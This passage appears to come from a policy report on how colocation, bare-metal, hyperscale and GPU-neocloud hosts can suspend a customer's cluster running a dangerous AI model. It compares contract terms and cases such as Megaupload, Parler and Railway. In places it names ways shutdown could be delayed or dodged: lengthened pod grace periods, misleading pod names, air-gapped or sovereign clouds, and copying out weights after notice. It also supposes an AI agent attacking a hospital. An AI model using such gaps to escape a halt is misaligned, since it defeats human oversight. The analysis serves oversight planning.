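Under its published procedure for complaints about customers' content, Hetzner sends the customer a response form and sets a "reasonable deadline", with no fixed number of hours or days. If the customer misses the deadline, Hetzner sends an automatic reminder. A member of the abuse team then checks the content by hand, after which Hetzner may lock the address where people can reach it until the customer removes the content or submits an explanation.

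Hetzner cites two legal grounds for this: clause 8.4 of its general terms (*Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen*) and Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores as long as the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. A complaint therefore removes the host's protection unless the host reacts. This procedure suits a phishing page, which an employee can open and check, but not a training run, which publishes nothing and can't be seen from outside. Hetzner would presumably move faster against an attack in progress, since abuse and malware are both on its list of common reasons for locking a product. The list also includes non-payment.

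OVHcloud has more freedom to act without warning. Its *General Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to suspend a service immediately in urgent cases, which include a risk to the security of its systems, a request from an authority, and illegal or fraudulent use. It may also suspend customers for less urgent breaches of its terms.

Oracle's standard cloud agreement also covers its bare-metal servers. It allows suspension for a significant threat to the service's security or availability, for illegal acts, and for violations of the acceptable use policy. Oracle promises advance notice of suspension only where that is practicable and lawful, whereas a customer has 30 days to cure an ordinary breach before Oracle may terminate. During a suspension, Oracle also promises to make the customer's content available as it stood on the day of the suspension. This is fair to a company in a dispute with its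 host, but if the content is a dangerous model, it would also let the customer collect the latest checkpoint and resume elsewhere. Oracle would need a court order or a strong legal argument to refuse.

If the program on the example cluster were breaking into a hospital's computers, OVHcloud and Oracle could both power it off immediately without breaching these terms. With a training run that is alarming but legal, all three hosts would have much the same difficulty as a colocation host.

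### The end of Equinix Metal

Equinix also rented out bare metal. In 2020, it bought Packet, a bare-metal start-up, and renamed the service Equinix Metal. On 7 November 2024, it told customers by letter that it would close the service. According to Data Center Dynamics, two Equinix executives acknowledged in the letter that the decision might be disruptive and said that the company had already stopped selling Metal.

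Equinix closed its Metal service on schedule on 30 June 2026. Customers had until 11:59 p.m. Pacific time that day to move their work, and on 1 July they lost access to all their servers and data. Equinix permanently deleted the keys that customers and their software used to log in, released their internet addresses and private networks, and removed every ordinary user from their accounts. Account owners can still sign in until the end of 2026, but only to deal with payments and download invoices.

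Equinix took these steps for commercial reasons, but a host that wanted to shut out a single customer would do much the same things. The main difference is that Equinix gave almost twenty months' warning, ample time for customers to copy everything. It also recommended alternatives, including its own colocation halls and other companies' bare metal. Customers who chose colocation had to buy servers, but Equinix could no longer switch those servers off remotely.

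### Megaupload's servers

Hosts have much more practice at switching customers off than at looking after what remains. The longest-running example is Megaupload, a file-sharing site founded by Kim Dotcom that was once among the hundred most popular websites in the world. In January 2012, US prosecutors indicted Dotcom, the company and several associates for criminal copyright infringement and related offences. A court froze Megaupload's money on 12 January, and a week later federal agents searched the premises of Carpathia Hosting, which rented Megaupload 1,103 servers holding about 25 petabytes of data.

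Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) states that the government seized the servers in Virginia without removing them. The US government's *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012) denies any seizure and states that agents took servers offline, copied selected data for about a week, and left. According to both documents, prosecutors said on 27 January that they were finished and that the servers were now Carpathia's responsibility. Copying all 1,103 servers would have taken about 22,000 hours of work, or about 20 hours each.

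After ending Megaupload's contract, Carpathia would normally have erased the servers and rented or sold them to somebody else, as it did with any customer who left or stopped paying. This time, several parties had an interest in the data. Megaupload wanted it for its defence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted users to get their lawful files back, and the film studios' trade association wanted the material preserved for possible lawsuits. Megaupload offered to take the servers, but the prosecutors and the studios objected, and none of the others would take them.

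Carpathia therefore paid more than $9,000 a day to keep all the servers powered and connected in data centres. Nearly 570 of them were in an Equinix data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, where Carpathia was itself a tenant. By the time it went to court on 20 March, the bill had reached nearly half a million dollars. Its Equinix contracts were also ending, and it had to clear the space by 6 April. It spent $65,000 on moving the servers, which had a book value of $1.25 million, and the new space cost over $37,000 a month. According to Firstpost's report of the April hearing, the servers were disconnected and stored in a climate-controlled building in Harrisonburg, Virginia. The judge told the parties to negotiate, but they never reached an agreement.

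Carpathia told the court that it couldn't log in to the servers and could only delete the data. There must have been another way to reach the data, because the agents had copied some from the same machines, and a host that owns a server can start it from another system. But Carpathia had no passwords and no reason to pay for a job of that size.

Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, was one of the users who lost access to their work. He asked the court to arrange the return of his videos. The government replied that he could hire an expert at his own expense, and that if he had lost money he could sue Megaupload, or sue Carpathia for ending the lease. The last suggestion is a concern for hosts, because a host that suspends a customer may have to answer claims from that customer's users even if it has no contract with them.

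The data centre company QTS acquired the servers when it bought Carpathia in 2015. According to QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015), nobody had used them in any litigation since 2012, and storage now cost about $5,760 a month. That is roughly $5 per server per month, compared with about $245 when Carpathia kept them running. QTS asked for permission to dispose of them. By 2016 it was warning that many of the disks would probably fail (TorrentFreak, 2016). The following year it refused to release data without a court order or payment for the years of storage (FindLaw), and an appeals court declined to force the trial judge to rule (TorrentFreak, *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*). Dotcom has fought extradition from New Zealand for more than fourteen years. He lost his latest appeal on 1 July 2026 and can still try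 the Supreme Court (The Straits Times, *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US*).

Dutch investigators confiscated 60 servers that Megaupload owned and shipped them to the United States. Another 630 belonged to Leaseweb, which rented them to Megaupload. Leaseweb said in its *Statement on former client MegaUpload* (2013) that it stored these for over a year at its own cost without anyone asking for access or preservation. By its account, it then told Megaupload about its plans, got no answer, and in February 2013 began erasing the servers for new customers. Dotcom disputed this, saying that Leaseweb had never warned him and that he had repeatedly asked it to keep the data.

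A host that stopped the example cluster would face the same choice as Carpathia, at a higher price. If it could otherwise rent out the GPUs for $2 an hour each, keeping them idle as evidence would cost about $49,000 a day, more than five times what Carpathia paid. It could instead pull the ten drives from each machine, lock all 1,280 in a room, fit new ones and rent the cluster out again. Carpathia lacked this cheaper option because disks made up much of the value of Megaupload's servers, which held over 20 terabytes each, while a GPU server's value is mostly in its chips. The host would still need someone with authority to tell it how long to keep the drives, which the prosecutors in the Megaupload case declined to do for years.

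## Hyperscale clouds, from 2006: suspension as a software operation

Amazon Web Services began selling online storage in March 2006 and virtual machines that August, and Google and Microsoft later built their own clouds. Customers usually don't rent a particular server. They send requests to the host's control plane, which finds free hardware, starts a virtual machine on it and connects it to disks that are mostly elsewhere in the data centre. A hyperscaler would therefore have avoided much of Carpathia's trouble with the Megaupload data. If it stopped the example cluster, it could rent the GPUs to another customer the same day and leave the files where they were. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a hundred terabytes of checkpoints would cost around $2,000 a month, while leaving the GPUs idle would cost $49,000 a day.

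### What a suspension does

Each request to a cloud, such as to start a machine or read a file, carries a credential that identifies the customer's account. The host's software checks the credential and the account's status before acting on the request. To suspend a customer, the host changes that status. The customer then can't start machines, open the management website or download files.

Refusing requests doesn't stop machines that are already running, so a training run could continue until it next needed something from cloud storage. To stop the machines, the control plane sends a command to the virtualization software on each physical server. The customer's operating system may get a few moments to shut down before the virtualization software stops running it. The customer can't block this from inside the machine.

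The example cluster would be 128 virtual machines with eight GPUs each. The host can send all 128 stop commands at once, and the machines would probably all be off within a few minutes, though none of the three hyperscalers publishes a shutdown time for a cluster of that size.

According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, when Google suspends a project, which is a container for related machines and data, it shuts down the workloads, users lose access, and the owners get an email that explains how to appeal. Google can also suspend a user's cloud account, or a billing account, which stops everything that account pays for. Resellers of Google's cloud can suspend their own customers from a web page or through an API, so a reseller's software can do it without anyone logging in.

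Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and completes the deletion about 30 days later, though it deletes some data, such as files in Cloud Storage, well before those 30 days are up. If a billing account stays invalid for long, Google may permanently remove some resources.

Cloud GPU servers also have fast local drives, where training software keeps temporary data and sometimes its latest checkpoints. AWS wipes these drives when it stops a virtual machine, and Google normally does the same. An ordinary stop command can therefore destroy data that would have survived a forced power-off on rented bare metal, which is another reason to disconnect a cloud machine from the network before stopping it.

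Lifting a suspension doesn't restore everything. Google warns that customers may have to restart services by hand after a billing suspension. GPUs are scarce, and the host may have rented a suspended customer's GPUs to someone else unless the customer had reserved capacity.

### Stopping part of an account

A hyperscaler can reject a single credential, stop a single machine, close a project, or withdraw one service in one region while the rest of the account keeps running, whereas a circuit breaker cuts power to everything on its circuit.

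AWS has an automated tool of this kind. When it finds a customer's access key posted publicly, for instance in code on GitHub, it can attach a "quarantine" policy to the user who owns the key. The policy blocks the requests thieves usually make, such as launching new machines. Existing machines keep running, so a false alarm does the customer little harm. A host could similarly slow a suspicious AI developer by cutting its GPU quota, the maximum number of GPUs it may start, to the number already running.

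How precisely the host can target a suspension depends on how the customer has organised its account. If the example customer trains a model on 64 machines in one project and runs a chatbot on the other 64 in a second project, the host can stop the training and leave the chatbot running. If all 128 machines are in one project with uninformative names, the host can still stop any of them but has to guess which ones are training.

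Even a precise suspension can have wide effects, as Railway's users found when they couldn't reach applications on other hosts either.

### The AWS, Google and Microsoft terms

The three companies' standard terms give them different amounts of freedom to suspend service. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and Google's published terms expressly don't apply to customers who signed a separate offline version.

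| | AWS Customer Agreement | Google Cloud terms | Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Security risk to AWS or any third party; possible liability; fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | Breach of the acceptable use policy or other restrictions; protection of Google or its customers; suspected break-in; legal requirement; late payment | Breach of the acceptable use policy or other terms; unauthorized access to customer data; ignored infringement claim; non-payment |
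| Notice | Suspension can take effect as soon as AWS gives notice | 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy; none for the other triggers | Before suspension, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once; 30 days for non-payment |
| Duty to keep the suspension narrow | None | None on scope; Google must lift an immediate suspension once the cause is gone | Yes, on both scope and duration |
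| What can follow | Termination if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, or at once if it can't be fixed | Termination for a material breach not cured within 30 days, or at once if it can't be cured | Termination and deletion of data after 60 days |

AWS (2026) has the widest powers. It may suspend "any portion or all of the Services immediately upon notice to you" if it reasonably determines that one of its triggers applies. One trigger is use that "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability", which covers many things customers do.

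Google Cloud (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy, after which it may suspend "all or part" of their use. But the next clause lets Google suspend immediately for a breach of section 3.3, which forbids customers to use the services in violation of that same policy. Read literally, this exception cancels the 24 hours. A customer would answer that this reading leaves the 24-hour rule with no effect, and courts prefer readings that give every clause some effect. Google tells customers that it might suspend a project without warning if the violation creates an emergency security issue, which suggests that it gives the 24 hours in less urgent cases.

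Microsoft accepts the tightest limits on its power to suspend. Its online agreement, dated March 2019 and still on its website, requires a suspension to apply to "the minimum necessary part of the Online Services" and last "only while the condition or need exists". Its Product Terms similarly commit Microsoft to suspending service for violations of the acceptable use policy "only to the extent reasonably necessary". If twenty of the example cluster's 128 machines were attacking a hospital and Microsoft knew which twenty, it would have to leave the other 108 running. If it couldn't tell them apart, it could reasonably argue that stopping all 128 was necessary.

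All three companies could stop the attack at once. AWS's suspension trigger mentions third parties, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital is an AWS customer. Google would rely on its acceptable use policy, because its clause on protecting people from harm covers only Google, its customers and their users. Microsoft's policy forbids breaking into other people's networks.

AWS and Google can drop a customer over an alarming but legal training run more easily than most colocation and bare-metal contracts allowed. AWS may end its agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and Google Cloud reserves the same right for its cloud platform. Microsoft's termination clause gives it no such right over an ordinary paid subscription. Thirty days is too long to wait in an emergency, because a developer could finish its training run or move it in that time. AWS could also try to suspend the customer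 immediately by arguing that the model might expose someone to liability. That argument is easier to make at AWS than anywhere else, but it is still weak if the model has harmed nobody.

The companies also differ in how much they may inspect to find violations. Google may review a customer's applications and data to investigate possible violations. AWS promises not to access customer content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Google also runs automated tools to detect abuse of its own AI services, and it may log a customer's prompts when the tools detect something suspicious.

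Google's powers have grown. Google Cloud's list of changes shows that it updated its right to protect its services and customers in July 2023 and added the clause on AI abuse in October 2024. In September 2026 Google added a right to suspend some customers who pay by slower methods, such as bank transfer, when it reasonably expects them not to pay. It also added a right to terminate at once for a breach that it reasonably considers impossible to cure. Both changes appear in a comparison of the old and new wording by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

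In October, Google extended its restrictions on customers to cover their use of "AI Agents", according to a machine-written summary on the same service. If Google can still suspend customers immediately for breaking those restrictions, it can now do so when a customer's agent breaks them. ConductAtlas reports that the 24-hour rule also remains, so the same tension between the two clauses applies to agents.

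A customer that a hyperscaler suspends by mistake can expect little compensation. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or for the unavailability of its services, and a suspended customer can't claim the usual credits for downtime. Google excludes lost revenue, and Microsoft excludes losses from business interruption. All three cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. The cap would be about $18 million for the example cluster at $2 per GPU-hour, but the exclusions would probably eliminate most of the claim before the cap mattered. The main remedy is to get the account back quickly, by appeal or through a court.

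### WikiLeaks and Parler

WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010 and moved its site onto Amazon's servers around then, while attackers were flooding its Swedish host with traffic. On 30 November, staff of the Senate homeland security committee, which Joe Lieberman chaired, asked Amazon about hosting the site. Amazon told them the next morning that it had stopped.

Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted the decision, which came about a day after the committee's questions. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms because it didn't own the rights to the cables and couldn't have checked 250,000 documents carefully enough to avoid endangering people. The site was unavailable for some hours, then reappeared with the cables on its Swedish host, Bahnhof.

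AWS took much longer to suspend Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. From mid-November 2020 it sent Parler examples of violent posts, 98 by AWS's count. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS emailed Parler on Saturday 9 January to say it would suspend the account just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move. The site went offline on schedule, a little over a day after the notice.

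Parler sued on 11 January, arguing among other things that the agreement gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January to order AWS to restore the service. Under the agreement at the time, AWS could terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and Parler hadn't denied that it was in violation. AWS can still suspend a customer immediately, but it can now turn a suspension into termination only if the problem can't be fixed or the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of the suspension.

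Parler came back on 15 February, five weeks after AWS cut it off, once it had rebuilt its systems and found another company willing to host it. WikiLeaks, a fairly simple website, was able to do this in hours. An AI developer would fall somewhere between the two, because its files are easy to copy but a thousand GPUs are harder to find than a web server.

The current agreement doesn't require AWS to make the kind of offer it made to Parler. Customers normally get 30 days after termination to retrieve their content, but not when AWS terminates for cause. AWS could therefore withhold the checkpoints from the customer. Oracle would find this harder, because it promises to make content available during a suspension.

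### An Israeli intelligence unit and Nayara Energy

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft announced an outside review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the first report, its president, Brad Smith, said the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry.

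Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit, as a cloud allows, and said its work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue. It made the decision without reading the customer's files. Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and internal messages, and had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, such as the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

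According to The Guardian, however, the unit moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled any services.

On 22 July 2025 Microsoft cut off Outlook email and Teams, its messaging service, for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had put Nayara under sanctions four days earlier. Nayara complained that Microsoft had given no notice, although Nayara had paid for its licences, and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, two days after Nayara made its petition public.

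Nayara lost office software, not computing power, but a host suspends both by changing what an account may do. The case also shows how a host can act too quickly on a legal risk. Microsoft is American, the customer was Indian and the sanctions were European, so it was far from obvious that Microsoft had to cut Nayara off. AWS's terms would have made such a decision easy, because they allow suspension over a possible liability.

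### Undoing the Railway suspension

Google's suspension of Railway in May 2026, apparently by mistake, is the clearest recent case of a hyperscaler cutting off a large customer. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services and databases on it. The article also states that the suspension followed suspicious activity, though Google had not publicly confirmed this.

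Railway worked out at 22:19 UTC that Google had suspended its account. It filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and contacted its account manager at Google, who helped directly. Railway regained access seven minutes later. Most customers can't get help that quickly. Google's reviewers normally answer an appeal within two business days, so a customer suspended on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday.

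After Railway regained access to its account, its disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately, Khanduri and De Arkland explain. The network came back more than an hour and a half after the disks, and Railway was still waiting to hear whether Google had caused that delay. GitHub then began limiting Railway's requests because so many systems were reconnecting at once, and some users couldn't log in. Railway declared the incident resolved at 07:58, nine and a half hours after Google had restored the account.

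The example cluster would be easier to restore, since 128 similar machines have fewer interdependent parts than a platform with 10 million services. It would still have to load its last checkpoint, and its GPUs would have to be available.

Google also lost business because of the mistake. Railway plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that serve its users, and InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to Azure because of the outage. A hyperscaler that suspends accounts too readily will lose customers, and that probably restrains it more than anything in its terms.

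### How much of the speed is real

The execution times in these cases are short, and most of the delay came from deciding.

| Customer | First alarm | Cut-off | Time between them | Back in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | 30 November 2010 | 1 December 2010 | About a day | With another host, within hours |
| Parler | Mid-November 2020 | 10 January 2021 | About eight weeks | With another host, after five weeks |
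| Israeli intelligence unit | 6 August 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 50 days | Microsoft had not announced any restoration |
| Nayara Energy | 18 July 2025 | 22 July 2025 | Four days | After about eight days |
| Railway | Unknown | 19 May 2026 | Unknown | Access within minutes, stable after about eight hours |

If a hyperscaler takes 50 days to decide to suspend a customer, it arguably matters little that it can then do so in minutes while a colocation host needs three hours to open 192 breakers. Both would spend most of the time consulting their lawyers.

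This is true when the host has to judge what a customer is doing and whether it is acceptable, as with Parler and the Israeli unit. A legal training run that worries outside experts would be another such case. The host gets its information from journalists or critics, the customer disputes it, and the host's reputation suffers whichever way it decides. The control plane does not make that decision any quicker.

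It is less convincing about problems that software can recognise. AWS quarantines leaked keys automatically, and Railway reports that Google's action against it was automated. A program that spreads from machine to machine, scans thousands of addresses or starts hundreds of GPU machines with stolen credentials looks much like ordinary cloud abuse, which hyperscalers deal with constantly. An AI system that behaved this way might set off existing alarms even if nobody knew it was an AI system, but one that did its damage through normal-looking traffic would not.

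The table also overstates typical decision times, because its customers were famous or politically important and such cases reach the newspapers. Hyperscalers cut off many small accounts for fraud and malware without publicity, and presumably decide those cases much faster. Unfortunately, a frontier AI developer resembles the famous customers. It spends far more than a fraudster and has lawyers and a direct line to the host's executives.

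Fast execution matters even when the decision is slow, because a customer with warning can move its data. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive, and Parler got a day's notice. If a host needs three hours to stop the example cluster after deciding to, the customer has three hours to copy out a model that takes only minutes to transfer. A hyperscaler can decide in secret and act before the customer notices, although AWS's terms require notice at the moment of suspension.

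A hyperscaler can also restrict part of a customer's service while it is still deciding what to do. It could block the example cluster's internet traffic for six hours while it investigates and let the training run continue inside. If the suspicion proves wrong, the customer has lost little more than six hours of internet access. The AWS and Google terms both allow partial suspension, and Microsoft's duty to keep a suspension narrow comes close to requiring it. A temporary block doesn't help if the training itself is dangerous, but it prevents most of the harm from a slow decision when the threat is an attack on outsiders or the theft of a model. As far as the public record shows, none of the five hosts' actions worked this way.

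### Where the software controls weaken

Hyperscalers also rent out some whole servers, known as bare-metal machines. AWS introduced them in 2017, and Google and Microsoft offer them too. The account controls still work on these servers, and the host can refuse requests, detach disks, isolate the server through a DPU or a similar card, and switch it off. But the host has no virtualization software underneath the customer's operating system, so it can't freeze the running machine or move it to other hardware without the customer noticing, and the server takes longer to start again.

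Hyperscalers sell some capacity that they don't own. When a hyperscaler rents GPUs from a neocloud, it may control the customer's account while another company controls the servers and the power.

Suspension tools are weakest in sovereign clouds, which are sold to governments and regulated companies on the promise that a foreign host can't read their data or cut them off. The term covers several quite different arrangements.

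In the mildest arrangement, the hyperscaler runs the servers and a local company holds the encryption keys. Google sells this as Data Boundary by Partners, which it called Sovereign Controls by Partners until August 2025. Google can't read stored data without the partner's permission, but it can still stop the machines. The partner can also keep a machine from restarting by withholding its key, because the machine needs the key to open its disks.

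In China, the local company 21Vianet operates Azure, and two others, Sinnet and NWCD, operate AWS's two regions. Customers need separate accounts there, so suspending a company's ordinary AWS account doesn't affect its machines in Beijing. AWS would have to ask the Chinese operator to act. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The American suppliers could stop sending software updates to these companies, but that would degrade their clouds over weeks or months and wouldn't immediately stop a training run.

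Google also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs on hardware in the customer's own facility or a partner's. It has no connection to Google or the internet, so Google cannot send it a stop command.

Cases like Nayara's make these products easier to sell. In April 2025, three months before it cut Nayara off, Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost. This is reassuring for a government that fears losing its email. But if the customer were running a dangerous AI system, the same promise would delay the decision to suspend it, and a handover to a partner would leave Microsoft without the tools to halt it.

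## GPU neoclouds, from the late 2010s: cloud controls over bare-metal machines

A hyperscaler that rents out a whole server gives up the virtualization software that makes suspension easy. Some neoclouds routinely rent out whole servers. CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner in 2017 and later began renting out GPUs. Lambda, which sold computers for machine learning, opened its GPU cloud in 2018. Many of their customers want all eight of a server's GPUs at full speed, and a virtual machine adds little they need. CoreWeave therefore omits the virtual machine and puts its controls on a card inside each server and in the software that distributes work among the servers.

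### CoreWeave's controls

CoreWeave's main product is a cluster that runs Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to servers (called nodes) and restarts them when something fails. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes directly on the servers, without virtual machines, although it can run individual pods, the units of running software in Kubernetes, inside virtual machines. CoreWeave manages the cluster's control plane, and the customer decides what to run.

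Every server has a DPU, the network card that its operating system can't reconfigure. According to CoreWeave's *Nimbus*, a controller in CoreWeave's own management cluster directs the software on these cards. That software determines which private network a server belongs to and how its traffic reaches the internet, while the switches in the racks only forward packets. CoreWeave already uses it to put each server on the right customer's network, and would isolate the example cluster by changing the rules on 128 cards. A training run could then continue for a while on the GPUs' separate InfiniBand network.

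CoreWeave's *Node state transitions in CKS* lists what the company's automation does to a faulty server. It can keep new work off the server, evict its pods, restart it, power-cycle it with or without the DPU, or remove it from the customer's cluster for investigation. CoreWeave built these tools for broken hardware and doesn't present them as a way to stop a customer, but software that can evict a job from a faulty server can presumably evict one from a healthy server too.

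CoreWeave can also see more of a customer's workload than a traditional bare-metal host can. When a customer's job delays a repair, the cluster logs an event that names the pods responsible. CoreWeave could therefore evict a single misbehaving agent and leave the server's other pods running, which a host like Hetzner can't do.

However, the customer chooses the pod names, so a dishonest one can name an agent's pod "payroll". Many AI developers also schedule their training with Slurm, a job scheduler from supercomputing, and Slurm jobs on CoreWeave run inside Slurm's own pods. CoreWeave's automation tracks whether a job is running in such a pod, but this doesn't show what the job does.

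### Tools that wait for the customer

CoreWeave's repair software distinguishes between pending and immediate actions. A pending action keeps new work off the server and then normally waits for the customer's jobs to finish. Customers can label a pod as interruptible, but CoreWeave treats unlabelled pods as not interruptible. A three-month training run could delay a pending restart for most of that time, and a pod that keeps crashing and restarting can delay one indefinitely, so a pending action can't reliably stop an unwilling customer's work.

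An immediate action starts evicting pods at once. If the customer has labeled a pod for a graceful exit, though, the server waits until that pod shuts down or its grace period runs out. The default grace period is 30 seconds, but the customer can change it, and CoreWeave mentions no maximum in its description. A hostile customer, or an AI system with permission to edit the cluster's settings, could try setting it to a week.

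CoreWeave has ways around this. It can cut traffic at the DPU without relying on the pods, and it can presumably force off all 128 servers through their management controllers in about a minute, as any bare-metal host could.

Restarting the servers is not enough to keep the customer's software off. CoreWeave's servers load a clean copy of the operating system at every start, which would remove a program hidden in it. But after an ordinary repair restart, the server rejoins the cluster and Kubernetes can start the customer's pods again. If staff remove a server, CoreWeave's software automatically delivers a replacement, usually after 20 to 40 minutes unless it has prepared one in advance. To prevent this, staff would have to override the automation or suspend the account. Shutting down the Kubernetes control plane doesn't help much either, since pods already running generally keep running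 without it.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on which tool CoreWeave uses. If it isolates the servers, the customer can resume work almost immediately once the network rules are restored. If it sends them for investigation, a server that needs the full set of tests takes about 48 hours to return to service. At $2 per GPU-hour, 48 hours without the whole example cluster is about $98,000 in lost rental. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, notes that bare-metal machines take longer to hand over than virtual machines because the operating system has to change between customers.

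A cooperative customer can stop its own cluster by deleting its node pool, the group of servers it has ordered. CoreWeave's *Manage Node Pools* warns that the software removes the servers without waiting for work to finish. The removal can still "take some time", and CoreWeave doesn't specify how long.

### Lambda and Verda

Lambda rents out single virtual machines by the hour and clusters by the week. Lambda's *1-Click Clusters* describes clusters of 16 to 512 GPUs, so the example customer would need two of the largest. Each cluster also has three management servers with public internet addresses. Customers can log in to these and from there reach the GPU servers, which are on a private network.

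Blocking only the three management servers would not fully cut off a cluster. Customers could still open a session on any server through Lambda's website, and every GPU server has two direct internet connections of 100 gigabits per second each. Using both at full speed, one server could send out a one-terabyte model in 40 seconds. To prevent that, Lambda would have to block the GPU servers too.

Verda, a Finnish host formerly called DataCrunch, offers clusters of up to 16 GPU servers that all use one login server as their internet gateway and firewall. The example customer would need eight such clusters, so Verda could cut all of the customer's GPU servers off from the internet by blocking eight login servers. It should do this from outside the login servers, because a customer with administrator rights on them might be able to undo a change made inside. Like Lambda and other hosts that run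 their own clouds, Verda can presumably also power off its machines and lock accounts.

| Halting tool | CoreWeave | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Removing servers | Software already does this for repairs, but also sends replacements | Terminates a virtual machine or ends a cluster reservation |
| Isolating the network | Rules on each server's DPU | Firewall rules; in clusters, every server has its own internet connections to block |
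| Powering off | Software already resets and power-cycles servers; holding them off is an inference | Presumably through the virtualization software or the management controllers |
| Disabling the account | Yes, under its terms | Yes, at least for unpaid bills under its older billing rules |

When a Lambda cluster reservation ends, the customer loses everything on the servers' local drives. Each GPU server has 24 terabytes of local storage, or about three petabytes across the example cluster. Lambda warns that terminating a virtual machine also deletes all its data. Files on Lambda's separate storage service survive, and customers can attach that storage to other machines. Any ordinary virtual machines the customer rented alongside the cluster also keep running. If Lambda ended only the cluster, the customer could therefore use another machine to download checkpoints saved there. To prevent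 this, Lambda would have to suspend the account too.

Lambda also sells a managed version in which it installs Kubernetes and handles most daily operations. Administrators of a Kubernetes cluster can normally list and delete the pods in it, so Lambda can probably stop a single program, as CoreWeave can. On a customer-managed cluster, Lambda would have to stop whole servers.

### CoreWeave's standard terms

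CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) let it suspend or delete an account "at any time" for non-payment, late payment or failure to keep valid payment details on file, so an expired credit card could be enough. Another sentence in the same section lets CoreWeave suspend API access for late payment after written notice, which fits awkwardly with "at any time".

CoreWeave bills for on-demand computing monthly, after use, and customers have 15 days to pay invoices of $20,000 or more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the example cluster would cost about $1.5 million a month. CoreWeave could cut off the customer on the sixteenth day after the invoice, whereas under Equinix's government form a customer has at least 40 days.

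If a customer with reserved capacity materially violates the terms, CoreWeave may suspend that capacity as soon as the violation happens or is discovered, with no cure period. It may also cancel the order in writing, effective at the end of the month in which the violation occurred. If CoreWeave discovered a June violation in September and canceled the order, the cancellation would date from the end of June.

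CoreWeave then refunds the unused part of the order, but charges its on-demand rate for the part already used. Suppose the example customer paid $18 million in advance for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, the on-demand rate is $3, and CoreWeave cancels after six months. The unused half is worth $9 million, but the extra $1 per GPU-hour for the first half reduces the refund to about $4.5 million. This assumes that CoreWeave credits the customer for what it has already paid for the first six months, which isn't explicit in the clause. On a harsher reading, the charge would use up the whole refund.

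CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) covers software much better than the colocation contracts do. It forbids breaking into other people's systems and spreading harmful software. If CoreWeave decides "in its good faith discretion" that a customer has broken the policy, it may suspend the service, delete or change content, or block traffic. An attack on a hospital from the example cluster would plainly break the policy.

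The policy also applies to violations that the customer did not intend or did not authorize. If an AI agent broke into the hospital against the customer's wishes, the customer couldn't escape suspension by showing that it hadn't told the agent to do it.

CoreWeave would also have a decent argument for stopping a training run that is legal but alarming. The policy forbids content that creates a risk to public safety, as well as harmful activities that would damage CoreWeave's reputation, and its list of forbidden uses is explicitly not exhaustive. A half-trained model on CoreWeave's disks is arguably content. Unlike Equinix's signed agreement, CoreWeave's standard terms contain no cure period that might override the policy. A customer would reply that an unreleased model isn't yet a risk to anyone, and that the clause seems to be about violent or abusive material. CoreWeave would need to show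 that it acted in good faith.

CoreWeave's terms also allow it to access and read any information it reasonably believes necessary to investigate a violation or protect the public's safety. AWS reserves no right this broad. But CoreWeave has no duty to investigate or act, and the policy leaves the timing entirely to the company. The largest customers negotiate their own contracts, which may narrow all of these rights.

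### Lambda's and NVIDIA's terms

Lambda warned on its older billing page that it might suspend an account if an invoice remained unpaid after four attempts to charge the customer's card. It could then terminate running machines and delete files without notice. Eventually it would delete everything, ban the customer permanently and pass the debt to collectors. The warning was still online in August 2025.

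Lambda's current *Billing* and *Managing billing* pages no longer include the warning. Lambda may still have the right, because its billing rules also refer customers to a separate Lambda Cloud Terms of Service. It now sends weekly invoices for virtual machines, so a customer who stops paying owes relatively little before Lambda notices. A customer who reserves a cluster has ten days to pay after Lambda approves the reservation, or risks losing it.

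The older warning is much harsher about files than Google or Oracle would be. Quick deletion would keep a customer from collecting a dangerous model's checkpoints, but it would also destroy the evidence.

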